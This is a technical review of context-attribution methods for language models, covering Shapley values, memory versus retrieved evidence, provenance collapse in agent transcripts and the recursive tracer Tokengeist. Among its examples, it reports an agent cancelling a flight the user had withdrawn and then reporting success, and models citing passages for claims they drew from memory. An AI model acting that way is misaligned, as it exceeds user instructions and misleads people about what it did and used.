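In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed supporting passages from the context of two-step questions, one at a time and in pairs. Removing both did far more harm than removing either one, which they describe as joint dependence. But if the model needed both passages, removing either one would do as much harm as removing both. Their result looks more like partial substitution, perhaps because a model that has one passage can often guess or recall the information in the other.

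### Shapley values for retrieved documents

Computing exact Shapley values requires the answer's probability for every subset of the sources. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, while 77 sentences have about 10²³. Nematov and colleagues therefore used ten documents per question, so they could compare methods that need less computation with the exact values. They took 100 questions from each of two collections, one biomedical and one general, and gave each question five relevant documents, four unhelpful ones on the same topic, and one irrelevant one. The models had roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters.

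Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear formula to sampled subsets and gives most weight to very small and very large ones, was the best approximation. ContextCite was a close second. The researchers also tried every combination of k documents to find the set whose removal lowered the answer's likelihood most, then tested how well each method identified that set. The figures below are for Mistral 7B on the general questions.

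| Method | Share found, k = 2 | Share found, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 80% | 78% |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 subsets | 79% | 76% |
| ContextCite, 100 subsets | 80% | 77% |
| Leave-one-out | 57% | 61% |

Picking five of the ten documents at random would find 50% of the relevant ones on average, so leave-one-out did little better than chance at k = 5. This is likely because the five relevant documents overlap.

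Nematov and colleagues then wrote 20 invented cases for each kind of relationship between documents. When two near-duplicates both contained the answer, the one placed first got the higher score in either order, which they call position bias. Their example suggests another explanation. Mistral used the wording of whichever document came first, answering that people greet each other by "touching elbows" in one order and with an "elbow-touch greeting" in the other. Because the method scored the probability of that exact wording, the first document may have deserved the extra credit.

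In two-step cases, every method gave more credit to the document that stated the answer than to the one that supplied the link. This may also be reasonable. In one example, one document says that Lyra Vael is the planet's most popular actor and the other gives Lyra Vael's salary. Given only the salary document, a model might still output that salary when asked what the most popular actor earns. If the salary document alone gave the answer a probability of 0.6 and the other figures stayed as in the pure case, the Shapley values would be 0.65 for the salary and 0.15 for the link. Similarly, in a transcript, a tool result containing the final figure will tend to outscore the message that identified which customer or city to look up.

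Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, used Shapley values to test whether models rely on the documents that search software ranks highest. With ten documents, they sampled 100 subsets and averaged 200 fits to random parts of the sample, which brought the estimates closer to the exact values than a single fit did. A few documents typically received high scores and the rest clustered near zero. The document that the search software ranked first was not among the three highest-scoring documents for 16% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the models and questions. The 77.5% came from Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, and is not far above the 70% that a random ordering of ten documents would give. Llama may have already known many of the answers, in which case the differences between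 the documents' scores would be mostly noise.

Another way to reduce the computation is to change what v measures. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes a way to pay publishers for their contributions to AI search answers. It divides an answer into key points and values a set of sources by the best source it contains for each point, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two sources score 0.9 and 0.6 on the same point, they receive credit of 0.6 and 0.3. The formula handles competing sources well, but it can't account for a point that only a combination of sources can establish, unless someone breaks that point into smaller ones.

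*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with a simpler predictor. For each token in the answer, it looks for places in the context where similar preceding text led to the same token. It computes exact Shapley values for this predictor, but they are only a guess about the language model. A context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token, so paraphrased wording gets none.

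TokenShapley seems better at finding passages that support an output than at finding those that caused it. On QuoteSum, a set of 1,319 examples, it found the passage that people had marked as evidence 92.5% of the time with Llama 3, against 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal states. In a test on 1,000 news summaries, removing the sentences that TokenShapley scored highest lowered the summary's log-probability by 1.01, while removing those that ContextCite scored highest, using 64 ablations, lowered it by 1.38.

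### Measuring the change in every possible next word

Leave-one-out looks only at the probability of the recorded answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one sentence at a time, but compare the model's full probability distributions over the next token before and after. If P and Q are those distributions and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

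$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. The result ranges from 0 if P and Q are identical to 1 bit if they have nothing in common. A sentence's score is the sum of these results over all tokens of the answer.

Li and colleagues tested this on three question sets whose contexts averaged 4.8, 51.1 and 93.6 sentences, using four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often people had marked the top-scoring sentence as evidence, and reported an average improvement of about 10.7% over earlier methods. The score has no sign, so a sentence that counts against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

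The method also has the same problem with copies as leave-one-out. If the bridge question has only two possible answers, each document scores 0 when either one is enough and about 0.53 bits when both are needed. Comparing whole distributions doesn't help if removing a document leaves the distribution unchanged.

### Retrieved or remembered

A fact the model learned in training acts like one more copy of that fact among the sources, except that no ablation can remove it. If the model gives the bridge's opening year a probability of 0.85 without the documents and 0.9 with them, only 0.05 is left to divide among the documents. The other 0.85 is the baseline, and no source gets credit for it.

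The simplest way to check whether the model already knew the answer is to ask the question again without the documents. Researchers can also rule out memory in advance by inventing facts. In Ross and colleagues' study, accuracy without documents was 1% to 3%. Inventing facts works for experiments, but someone examining a real transcript can't choose what it is about.

A third approach is to edit the retrieved passages so that they contradict the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers that shared a value with the passages, usually a date, replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classed the original claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. For the four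 larger models, 89% to 100% of these memory-based claims still cited a passage.

These rates depend on the false value chosen. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, and changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model evidently overrules a document more often when the document's value is implausible. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the passage's value, gave the one it remembered and objected to the source. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unedited, which roughly doubled the measured rates because the titles sometimes still contained the original value. Running this test on a transcript would require changing every copy of the original value, including those in the model's own messages.

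*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that conflict tests confuse where an answer came from with how a model settles a disagreement between sources. Its dataset avoids conflict by using pairs of examples in which only the context or only memory can supply the fact. To see the problem, suppose a model knows the bridge's opening year and also reads it in a document. If we delete the document, the answer stays the same, so the document wasn't necessary. If we change the year in the document, the answer changes to match, so the document could override memory. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether the document or memory produced the original answer.

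This helps explain why removal scores did poorly when Abbas and colleagues used them to predict the outcome of the swap. They measured how often a score ranked a random memory-based claim and a random context-based claim in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without any context averaged 0.79. Averaging the comparison over the whole sentence lowered that to about 0.7, since most of the other words give little evidence of where the date came from.

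Even 0.79 is too low for routine use when few claims come from memory. A detector of about that quality might catch 72% of memory-based claims and wrongly flag 28% of the others. If 8 claims in 100 came from memory, it would flag about 32, only 6 of them correctly. Abbas and colleagues conclude that such a detector measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

### When a correct document scores near zero

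Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the software should report that the model used no evidence. This is reasonable when the passages are irrelevant or the model already knew the answer. It would be wrong in the bridge example, where both documents score 0 although together they raise the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Running the model once more with no documents would reveal the mistake. If the answer remains probable, the model probably knew it. If the probability falls sharply, the fact was in the context more than once, or the answer drew on many sources that each contributed a little.

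The next step is to remove all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues did this by covering text on PDF pages. They tested each model on 25 to 32 questions it had already answered correctly. When they covered only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy. Finding the copies automatically is harder. Matching key words and numbers also hid a lot of unrelated text, while having a model check each candidate passage was more precise but missed some copies.

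Removing all the copies shows that the answer depends on the fact, but it doesn't show which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks on A and B can reveal this. We could put a different false year in each document and see which year the model repeats, but the documents would then conflict, which they didn't in the original run.

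## Why does a single pass so often stop at the model's own last reply?

Much of the repeated information in a transcript comes from the model's own replies. When an assistant looks up a record and tells the customer what it found, the conversation contains both the record and the assistant's version of it. Later replies can build on the assistant's version alone. A method that scores all earlier text in one pass then tends to credit that version and miss the record. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

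### How a restatement takes the credit

In the airline conversation, turn 24 states that the customer is eligible, so the model can generate the refund promise in turn 28 without using the insurance record (turn 9) or the health reason (turn 23). It can attend to the tokens of turn 24 instead of the older ones. Removing turn 9 also changes little as long as turn 24 stays.

This redundancy is lopsided because the judgement can replace the record and the reason, but using them in place of the judgement requires the model to work out eligibility again.

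When fixed-transcript scoring removes turn 9, it keeps the recorded words of turn 24, but the model recomputes its internal states over those words. The score can therefore still reflect some of turn 9's influence. It leaves out turn 9's effect on which words the model chose in turn 24, which is probably most of the influence for a fact that the model looked up, interpreted and then stated.

When Tang and colleagues attributed the refund claim in a single pass, turn 27, a notice that the booking had been cancelled, scored highest. The notice contains nothing about insurance, and the pass missed both the health reason and the user ID. Collapse can't fully explain this, because if turn 24 had absorbed the credit, it would have scored highest. Turn 27 comes immediately before the claim, and an agent might not promise a refund until the cancellation had gone through. The notice may therefore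 have affected whether the model wrote turn 28, but not what it wrote about insurance.

Collapse also happens with methods that don't use attention. On TauBench, one pass of attention averaging found about 15% of the original user and system turns behind a claim, and one pass of ContextCite, which measures the effect of ablation, found about 24%. These figures depend partly on the software's cut-off, which kept at most three turns per pass and dropped any that scored less than 85% of the top score. A source with 80% of the top score therefore counted as missed.

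Another possible explanation is that a small open model processes GPT-4.1's conversations differently than GPT-4.1 did. To check this, Tang and colleagues had two open models regenerate the assistant turns and then attribute their own text. On the airline conversations, a single pass of attention averaging still found only 31% of the original sources for Llama 3.1 8B and 27% for Qwen2.5 7B. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the claims that remained after regeneration had shorter chains of dependencies than usual.

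### The same loss inside one long answer

Attribution can also stop at the model's own text within a single turn, if the model writes a long passage of reasoning before its answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B a task that required finding several linked items in a long text. The model answered directly in one condition and reasoned first in the other. For cases it answered correctly both ways, they attributed the final answer using AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network's layers.

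The reasoning received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. Pan and colleagues also ranked the input tokens alone and measured what share of the important ones came in the top tenth. That share was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned at length.

Since this ranking left out the model's own tokens, dilution can't explain the fall. If the reasoning had received 90% of the credit and the input tokens' shares had shrunk in proportion, their order would have stayed the same. Instead, the ranking did no better than picking a tenth of the input at random, probably because the model looked up the items while writing its reasoning, then copied them from there into the answer. Any direct influence the input still had on the answer came from other parts of the input.

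Many methods hide this by reporting scores only for the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which scores all earlier text for each output token, sets the scores of generated tokens to zero, and adds up the remaining scores for the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has three sentences: a shop has 5 boxes, each box holds 12 pencils, and the shop sells 20 pencils. The model writes "5 × 12 = 60" and then "60 − 20 = 40". For the final step, a scorer might give 60% of the credit to the model's own multiplication, 30% to the sentence about the sale, and 5% each to the sentences about the number of boxes and the pencils per box. If we drop the multiplication and rescale the rest, the sale gets 75% and the other two get 12.5% each. The sale looks six times as important as the number of boxes, although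 the answer depends on both.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. When they scored sentences by replacing them, the usual procedure covered only 19% to 26% of the necessary sentences, depending on the model. With Integrated Gradients, it covered 16% to 58%, so coverage depends heavily on the scorer. A sentence also fails this test if it gets too much credit, so an uncovered sentence was not necessarily overlooked.

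Reporting only the prompt sentences is riskier than stopping at a reply, because readers can't tell that most of the credit went elsewhere. When turn 24 is at the top of the list, they can see that the model wrote it and ask where its content came from.

### Separating depth from distance

Sources that are many steps back are usually many turns back as well, so the number of turns alone could explain some of the misses. Tang and colleagues separated the two effects by grouping sources by both steps and turns. The table shows the percentage of sources in each group that a single pass of attention averaging recovered.

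| Benchmark and distance | Depth 1 | Depth 2–3 | Depth 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, 1–4 turns back | 65.0 | 29.9 | – |
| ConFETTI, 5–9 turns back | 39.7 | 20.6 | 7.7 |
| ConFETTI, 10 or more turns back | 31.8 | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| TauBench, 1–4 turns back | 59.1 | 21.0 | – |
| TauBench, 5–9 turns back | 26.2 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| TauBench, 10 or more turns back | 18.6 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The table omits sources at least four steps deep but no more than four turns back. That combination requires a dependency at every turn, and Tang and colleagues say the 15 such cases they have are too few to draw conclusions from.

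Depth clearly matters when distance is similar. Among sources within four turns of the claim, recovery fell from 65.0% at depth 1 to 29.9% at depth 2–3 on ConFETTI, and from 59.1% to 21.0% on TauBench. But distance matters about as much. At depth 1, recovery fell to 31.8% on ConFETTI and 18.6% on TauBench in the group farthest from the claim. Tang and colleagues' claim that recovery falls far less with distance than with depth relies on the group they consider too small. A safer reading is that one or two extra steps lower recovery about as much as a much greater distance does, and that very few sources four or more steps deep are recovered at all.

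Provenance collapse explains the losses with depth better than the losses with distance, since a depth-1 source has no intermediate step that could receive the credit instead. Some depth-1 sources may have had such a step, if the model repeated the fact in a turn that the annotation left out. Attention also spreads over more tokens as a conversation grows, and distant turns may receive less of it than recent ones.

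The benchmark can't separate the effect of depth from that of tool use, because deep chains in these conversations almost always run through tool calls. A source three steps back is often a user's detail that became an argument in a call. It is untested whether depth does as much harm in ordinary conversation, where an assistant might restate a user's preference three times without calling a tool.

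### When the model itself lost the source

A low score can also be correct if the model never used the source. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how often models lose track of what users tell them. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and may keep that answer.

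Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces over several turns. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information. On coding and maths, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the final fifth. Models also cited documents from middle turns less often. In a task where each turn added documents to summarise, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from turn 8, compared with 8% for turn 2 or turn 3.

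Newer models still have this problem, though it varies widely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and found gaps on a scale from 0 to 1, including 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a gap in multi-step question answering that no retrieval method it tested could remove. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, although follow-up questions may simply be harder. By contrast, *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5's performance was nearly stable when it had to use earlier evidence in different states of a conversation, while open models got much worse.

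Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models can do the task but misread what the user wants. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that training can remove most of the gap between multi-turn and single-turn performance in small models. Their method brought models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

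If the melting rate gets a score near zero, the model may have ignored it or may have used it in an earlier reply that the final answer repeats. Rerunning the conversation with a different rate, several times if the output varies, would help tell these apart. If the model ignored the rate, the answers should stay much the same.

Probably few of the misses in Tang and colleagues' benchmark occur because the agent ignored its sources. Most of the claims are specific values such as IDs, dates and amounts, and an agent that gives the right booking number must have got it from somewhere in the conversation. The annotations mark only 58 of 683 claims in ConFETTI and 50 of 3,287 in TauBench as wrong or unsupported.

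### Is the last reply a wrong answer?

One could object that stopping at the last reply is not an error, because a single pass estimates direct effects. If the model read its own judgement in turn 24 and not the customer's record, turn 24 should get the credit. Walker and Ewetz define the scores they start from as direct effects, and Pan and colleagues say that standard methods capture "direct, local causal effects". Tang and colleagues explain collapse by saying that the model had no need to look at the source again, which implies that a low score for the source is accurate.

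This objection holds for the user ID in turn 3, which should have almost no direct effect on the refund claim. In such cases the mistake is to treat a direct effect as an account of where the information came from. But the objection doesn't explain why a cancellation notice outranked the eligibility judgement, or why attention averaging missed so many of the depth-1 sources in the table (35% to 41% of those within four turns and 68% to 81% of those ten or more turns back). Some of the missed sources may have had little influence on the model, since the annotations record what a claim needs and not what the model used, but it would be generous to assume this of most of them.

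Attention is also a doubtful measure of which replies matter. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction, replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its later replies again. On average, 31.5% of the replacements improved the final score, 10.8% lowered it and 57.6% made no difference. The effect had almost no relation to how close the reply was to the end. In Qwen3-14B, the attention a reply received did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal changed nothing. These tests measure only whether the final answer got better or worse, so they could miss a reply that changed just the wording. The effects were also somewhat unstable. Of 60 large effects that Li and colleagues checked, 43 came out the same way in all three runs.

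Sometimes the model's own reply is what the user needs to find. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and three turns later asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model carried over a distance setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. With the earlier reply removed, it wrote correct code. Tracing further back would lead only to the user's requests, which contained no mistake. Many follow-up messages also don't refer far back. In a sample of 150 real conversations, 40% of them referred to nothing earlier than the previous exchange.

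The refund is different because correcting turn 24 would probably change turn 28 but wouldn't show whether the database had the wrong insurance field or the model misread a correct one. The airline would need to know which to prevent the next mistaken refund.

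## How can attribution be traced back through turns and tool calls?

To find out whether the error in turn 24 came from the database or the model, someone has to attribute turn 24 to earlier text, and then attribute that text in the same way. Tokengeist, built by Tang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Brown University, automates this. It works with any single-pass scorer, reapplying it to each assistant turn the scorer picks out until it reaches text from a user or the operator.

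### From the claim back to the customer

Tokengeist starts with the target span and repeats these steps:

1. Split all turns before the current one into sentences and score each sentence with the base scorer.
2. Give each turn the score of its best sentence, and keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If one of these is a user or system turn, end that branch there.
4. If one is a tool result, draw an arrow to the nearest earlier assistant turn that called the tool, and explain that call next.
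5. If one is an assistant turn, explain it in the same way as the target.

The search goes at most eight arrows deep. If it reaches a turn it has already visited, it adds the new arrow but doesn't explain the turn again. A program wrote the tool result, so the model's attention can't explain its content, and step 4 uses a fixed rule instead.

After the search, Tokengeist prunes the weaker arrows. If s(v, u) is the score of the arrow from turn v to an earlier turn u, the arrow stays only if

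$$s(v,u) \ge 0.85 \cdot \max_{w} s(v,w)$$

The cut-off is relative because attention scores can't be compared across parts of a conversation.

In the airline conversation, the trace starts at the refund promise in turn 28 and goes back to the eligibility judgement in turn 24. From there, one branch ends at the customer's health reason in turn 23, and another goes to the insurance record in turn 9. Turn 9 is a tool result, so by the rule the trace moves next to the call that requested it. That call's arguments lead back through the earlier lookups to the user ID in turn 3. The refund promise and the user ID are 25 turns apart, but the longest single step covers only 15.

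It is less clear how the trace gets from turn 28 to turn 24. Its first step is the same as a single pass, where the cancellation notice in turn 27 scored highest, and Tang and colleagues prune both methods' graphs in the same way. If the single pass loses turn 24, the recursive trace has no direct arrow to it either. It would have to go through turn 27, from the notice to the cancellation call and then to the judgement. Recursion may therefore recover a turn that the first step missed, but the irrelevant notice stays in the graph.

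### Results with five scorers

Tang and colleagues compared three versions of each scorer: a single pass, a single pass plus the tool rule in step 4, and full recursion. Edge F1 measures how well the arrows match the annotated graph. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of drawn arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of correct arrows that the method drew). Source recall is the share of the original user and system turns that the method found. The table gives averages over four open models. The AttnTrace scorer combines attention from 30 random samples of the context.

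| Scorer, benchmark | Edge F1: single pass | plus tool rule | recursive | Source recall: single pass | plus tool rule | recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Attention, TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| AT2, ConFETTI | 40.2 | 58.5 | 72.4 | 39.1 | 56.0 | 92.5 |
| AT2, TauBench | 18.1 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 86.2 |
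| AttnTrace, ConFETTI | 24.5 | 34.2 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 86.6 |
| AttnTrace, TauBench | 11.8 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 28.1 | 32.1 | 64.8 |
| Similarity, ConFETTI | 26.7 | – | 37.4 | 58.5 | – | 80.7 |
| Similarity, TauBench | 10.3 | – | 14.7 | 39.8 | – | 76.5 |
| ContextCite, ConFETTI | 38.1 | – | 65.8 | 39.1 | – | 83.9 |
| ContextCite, TauBench | 17.1 | – | 48.6 | 24.0 | – | 78.2 |

Recursion helped every scorer on both benchmarks. With attention as the scorer, the tool rule alone produced more than half of the edge F1 gain on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. Anyone who uses a single-pass method on tool-using conversations could add this rule without any extra model calls. But it barely improved source recall on TauBench, because a call is usually only one step on a longer path to something the user said.

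ContextCite is a useful control because it measures the effect of ablation instead of reading attention weights. With recursion, its edge F1 was close to that of attention, and higher for two of the four models on TauBench. The benefit of recursion therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to attention. The AttnTrace results show that recursion can't make up for a weak scorer. AttnTrace found more original sources than plain attention in a single pass, but its recursive graphs were far less accurate, with an edge F1 of only 9.2 for Phi-4-mini on TauBench.

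The settings seem to matter less than the scorer. On held-out conversations, accuracy stopped improving at a depth of about four on ConFETTI and eight on TauBench, close to the average depths of the annotated graphs (3.6 and 6.9). With attention, keeping two candidates per turn instead of one raised edge F1 by only about 0.01, and a third added nothing. Pruning mattered far more, since without it, keeping three candidates filled the graphs with wrong edges and lowered edge F1 from 0.73 to 0.49. However, Tang and colleagues tested pruning and branching only on ConFETTI, where 30% of claims have several original sources. On TauBench, 73% of claims do, so extra candidates may help more there.

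Recursion also takes fairly little compute. The method never explains the same turn twice and doesn't need to score tool results, so it avoids the thousands of scoring calls that three candidates at each of eight steps could otherwise require. With attention, a trace took about 0.6 seconds per claim on ConFETTI and 1.2 on TauBench. The similarity scorer took 0.16 seconds. ContextCite averaged 23 and 70 seconds respectively, and its slowest trace took nearly 14 minutes.

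### How much of the gain comes from the way the methods are compared?

A single pass can draw arrows only from the target, which puts a ceiling on its edge F1. If the annotated graph has E arrows and p of them start at the target, a perfect single pass draws exactly those p. Its precision is 1, its recall is p/E, and therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{p+E}$$

The airline graph has at least five arrows and only one starts at the claim, so no single pass could score an edge F1 above 33 out of 100. If every graph were a simple chain of average depth, the ceiling would be about 43 on ConFETTI and 25 on TauBench. These are rough estimates because real graphs branch and vary in depth, but attention's single-pass scores of 38.4 and 18.8 look much better when compared with them. Most of the gain in edge F1 was probably impossible for any single-pass method.

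Source recall has no such ceiling, since a single pass can return any earlier turn. But the comparison is still uneven, because the single pass returns at most three turns, and often fewer after pruning. Tokengeist's graphs have about 7 turns on ConFETTI, where conversations average 16.8 turns, and about 18 on TauBench, where they average 27.3. These sizes may describe the graphs before pruning. Even so, a method that returns more turns will find more sources, so a fairer test would let the single pass return as many turns as Tokengeist does.

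Tang and colleagues also report that the share of relevant turns with any non-zero score falls from about 70% at one step from the target to below 20% at two. Attention gives every earlier turn at least a little weight, so the zeros must come from the limit on how many turns the method keeps. The scores therefore don't show how low the missing sources ranked, which could have been fourth or twentieth.

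Another measure, node F1, scores the set of turns found and ignores the arrows. Unlike source recall, it penalises surplus turns. With attention, recursion raised node F1 from about 43 to 80 on ConFETTI and from 22 to 69 on TauBench. The three-turn limit lowers the single-pass figures here too. Returning every earlier turn would be a useful baseline. If 10 of 20 earlier turns were correct, it would score 67, about as good as Tokengeist on TauBench. The true proportion may well be lower, but the paper's three controls (the tool rule, similarity and ContextCite) don't rule out the possibility that this baseline would do about as well.

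The right endpoints are also easier for Tokengeist to find because its branches end at user and system turns, and the annotated sources are turns of the same kinds. In customer service, many lookups start from an ID that the customer gave near the beginning, so a trace can take wrong steps and still end in the right place. This seems to have happened with the similarity scorer, which reached 76.5% of the sources on TauBench even though most of the path it reported was wrong (edge F1 of 14.7).

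The fairest evidence for Tokengeist comes from comparing two recursive traces, one using attention and the other similarity, since the single-pass ceiling applies to neither. With the same search and pruning, attention had an edge F1 of 70.3 on ConFETTI and 52.5 on TauBench, while similarity had 37.4 and 14.7. Attention evidently carries information about how the annotated turns connect. Getting these connections right matters more than source recall to someone debugging an agent, because wrong intermediate steps would send them to check the wrong turn.

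### Explaining a whole turn when only part of it mattered

Tokengeist explains a short span at the first step but an entire turn at every later step, because it tracks only which turn it reached, not what made that turn relevant. Suppose turn 24 had also quoted a cancellation fee from a fare table. Explaining all of turn 24 could then lead to the fare table, which has nothing to do with the insurance. If this happens at several steps, the trace can drift away from the origins of the claim and into unrelated parts of the conversation.

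An obvious remedy is to explain only the highest-scoring sentence, which the scorer has already found. Tang and colleagues leave this for future work. They say that it would first require defining what it means to trace a fragment of a longer model turn, and that the graphs would become much larger and harder to prune. The size of the graphs seems the more serious problem, because the target span is itself a fragment of a turn and the method explains it without difficulty.

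Tokengeist also traces output only to earlier turns, so if a model calculates a total at the start of a message and uses it at the end, the trace leaves out the calculation.

The tool rule also has gaps. GPT-4.1 often makes several calls in one turn, and explaining that turn mixes the sources of all their arguments. The rule also ignores changes the agent made to the outside world. Suppose an agent changes a passenger's seat in turn 10 and looks up the booking in turn 20. The booking shows the new seat because of turn 10, but the rule links the new seat only to the lookup. The benchmark can't detect this error because its annotators were told to follow the same rule.

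When a claim is wrong, the trace leads to what caused the mistake, which isn't always what someone needs to recognise it. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The correct trace leads to the first request, because the agent acted on it. On wrong claims like this, recursion with attention raised the F1 for finding the source of the error from 0.16 to 0.66, but the F1 for finding the evidence that would have corrected it stayed just below 0.3.

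### Tracing a conversation that another model wrote

Tokengeist needs only a recorded conversation, so it can trace agents whose internals are closed. On TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, but the attention weights come from the small open models that read them.

Tang and colleagues tested whether this matters with a replay in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B attributed assistant turns they had written themselves. The replay kept the recorded user messages and tool results, so each new tool call had to be equivalent to the recorded one for its result to fit. The model had up to eight attempts at each call, and the software kept the closest of four candidates for each reply. The models reproduced only 44% to 51% of the calls. Claims counted only if the model had written every assistant turn on the annotated path, which left 242 to 398 claims per model and benchmark.

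Recursion still scored much higher than a single pass. With attention, it raised Llama's edge F1 from 52.5 to 83.0 on ConFETTI and from 32.1 to 58.7 on TauBench. Qwen's results were similar. These scores are higher than in the main test, possibly because the surviving claims have shorter paths.

A model writes one token at a time, while an attribution method reads the finished text in a single pass. In the replay, Tang and colleagues also compared Llama's attention weights in the two cases for 36 turns. They found almost no difference, and the three highest-ranked turns were the same every time. But when they left out the system prompt that Llama had when writing, the top three matched in none of the TauBench turns and only 8.3% of the ConFETTI turns. Attribution therefore requires the exact input, including instructions that a saved conversation may omit.

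Tang and colleagues argue that these results justify using one model to read another's transcript, since recursion beats a single pass in both settings. The results support using a stand-in model to find the turns that contain the relevant information. They don't show that the trace matches what GPT-4.1 used when it wrote the claim, because every score compares a trace with annotations of what the claim requires.

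The trace can also change considerably depending on which model reads the conversation. On the same TauBench conversations, recursion with AT2 reached an edge F1 of 62.8 with Qwen as the reader and 40.3 with Llama. GPT-4.1 computed each answer in only one way, so at least one of these sets of graphs, and possibly both, must often be wrong about how it did so.

### When the history is missing

Tokengeist relies on the transcript containing what the model read, but software often shortens the history of a long-running agent. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents use a model to summarise the conversation and replace the history with the summary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate.

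If someone has kept the original history, a trace can continue past the summary by treating it as an assistant turn and explaining it against the text that the summarising model read. Otherwise the trace has to stop. *KVMem* (2026) gives the underlying reason. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

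If one customer has basic cover and another has full cover, a summary might describe each as "the customer is insured", and no attribution method can recover the difference from those words. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that prose summaries erase the provenance an agent would need to revisit its own reasoning. If the software inserts the summary with a user role label, Tokengeist will end the branch there and attribute the model's text to the user.

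Summaries also contain new material. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, produced during tasks in simulated apps. A separate model judged whether each entry contained information from a tool output or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers had no such source, but 67.7% of the open to-dos and 86.1% of the pending user requests had none. Min and Chen call these figures upper bounds because the judge tended to be strict. They also didn't count the user's original instructions as a source, so an entry that faithfully restated a request could count as unsupported. The figures therefore don't measure how much the model invented.

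Errors in a summary can lead an agent to take the wrong action. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles, as the friend had requested. In the summary, this became a to-do to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs, of which 29 failed through an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs and 3 contradicted them. Many of the failures were repeats of the same few tasks, but counting each combination of task and failure type once still gave 15 cases out of 19. For these failures, a trace that stopped at the summary would have found the faulty text but not the instruction that the summary distorted.

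Sometimes the saved transcript contains more than the model received. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results on the server before the prompt reaches Claude, while the developer's application keeps the full history. A scorer that reads the saved version can credit a tool result that was cleared before Claude wrote the answer. To avoid this, the developer would have to save each edited prompt or reapply the same clearing rules before tracing.

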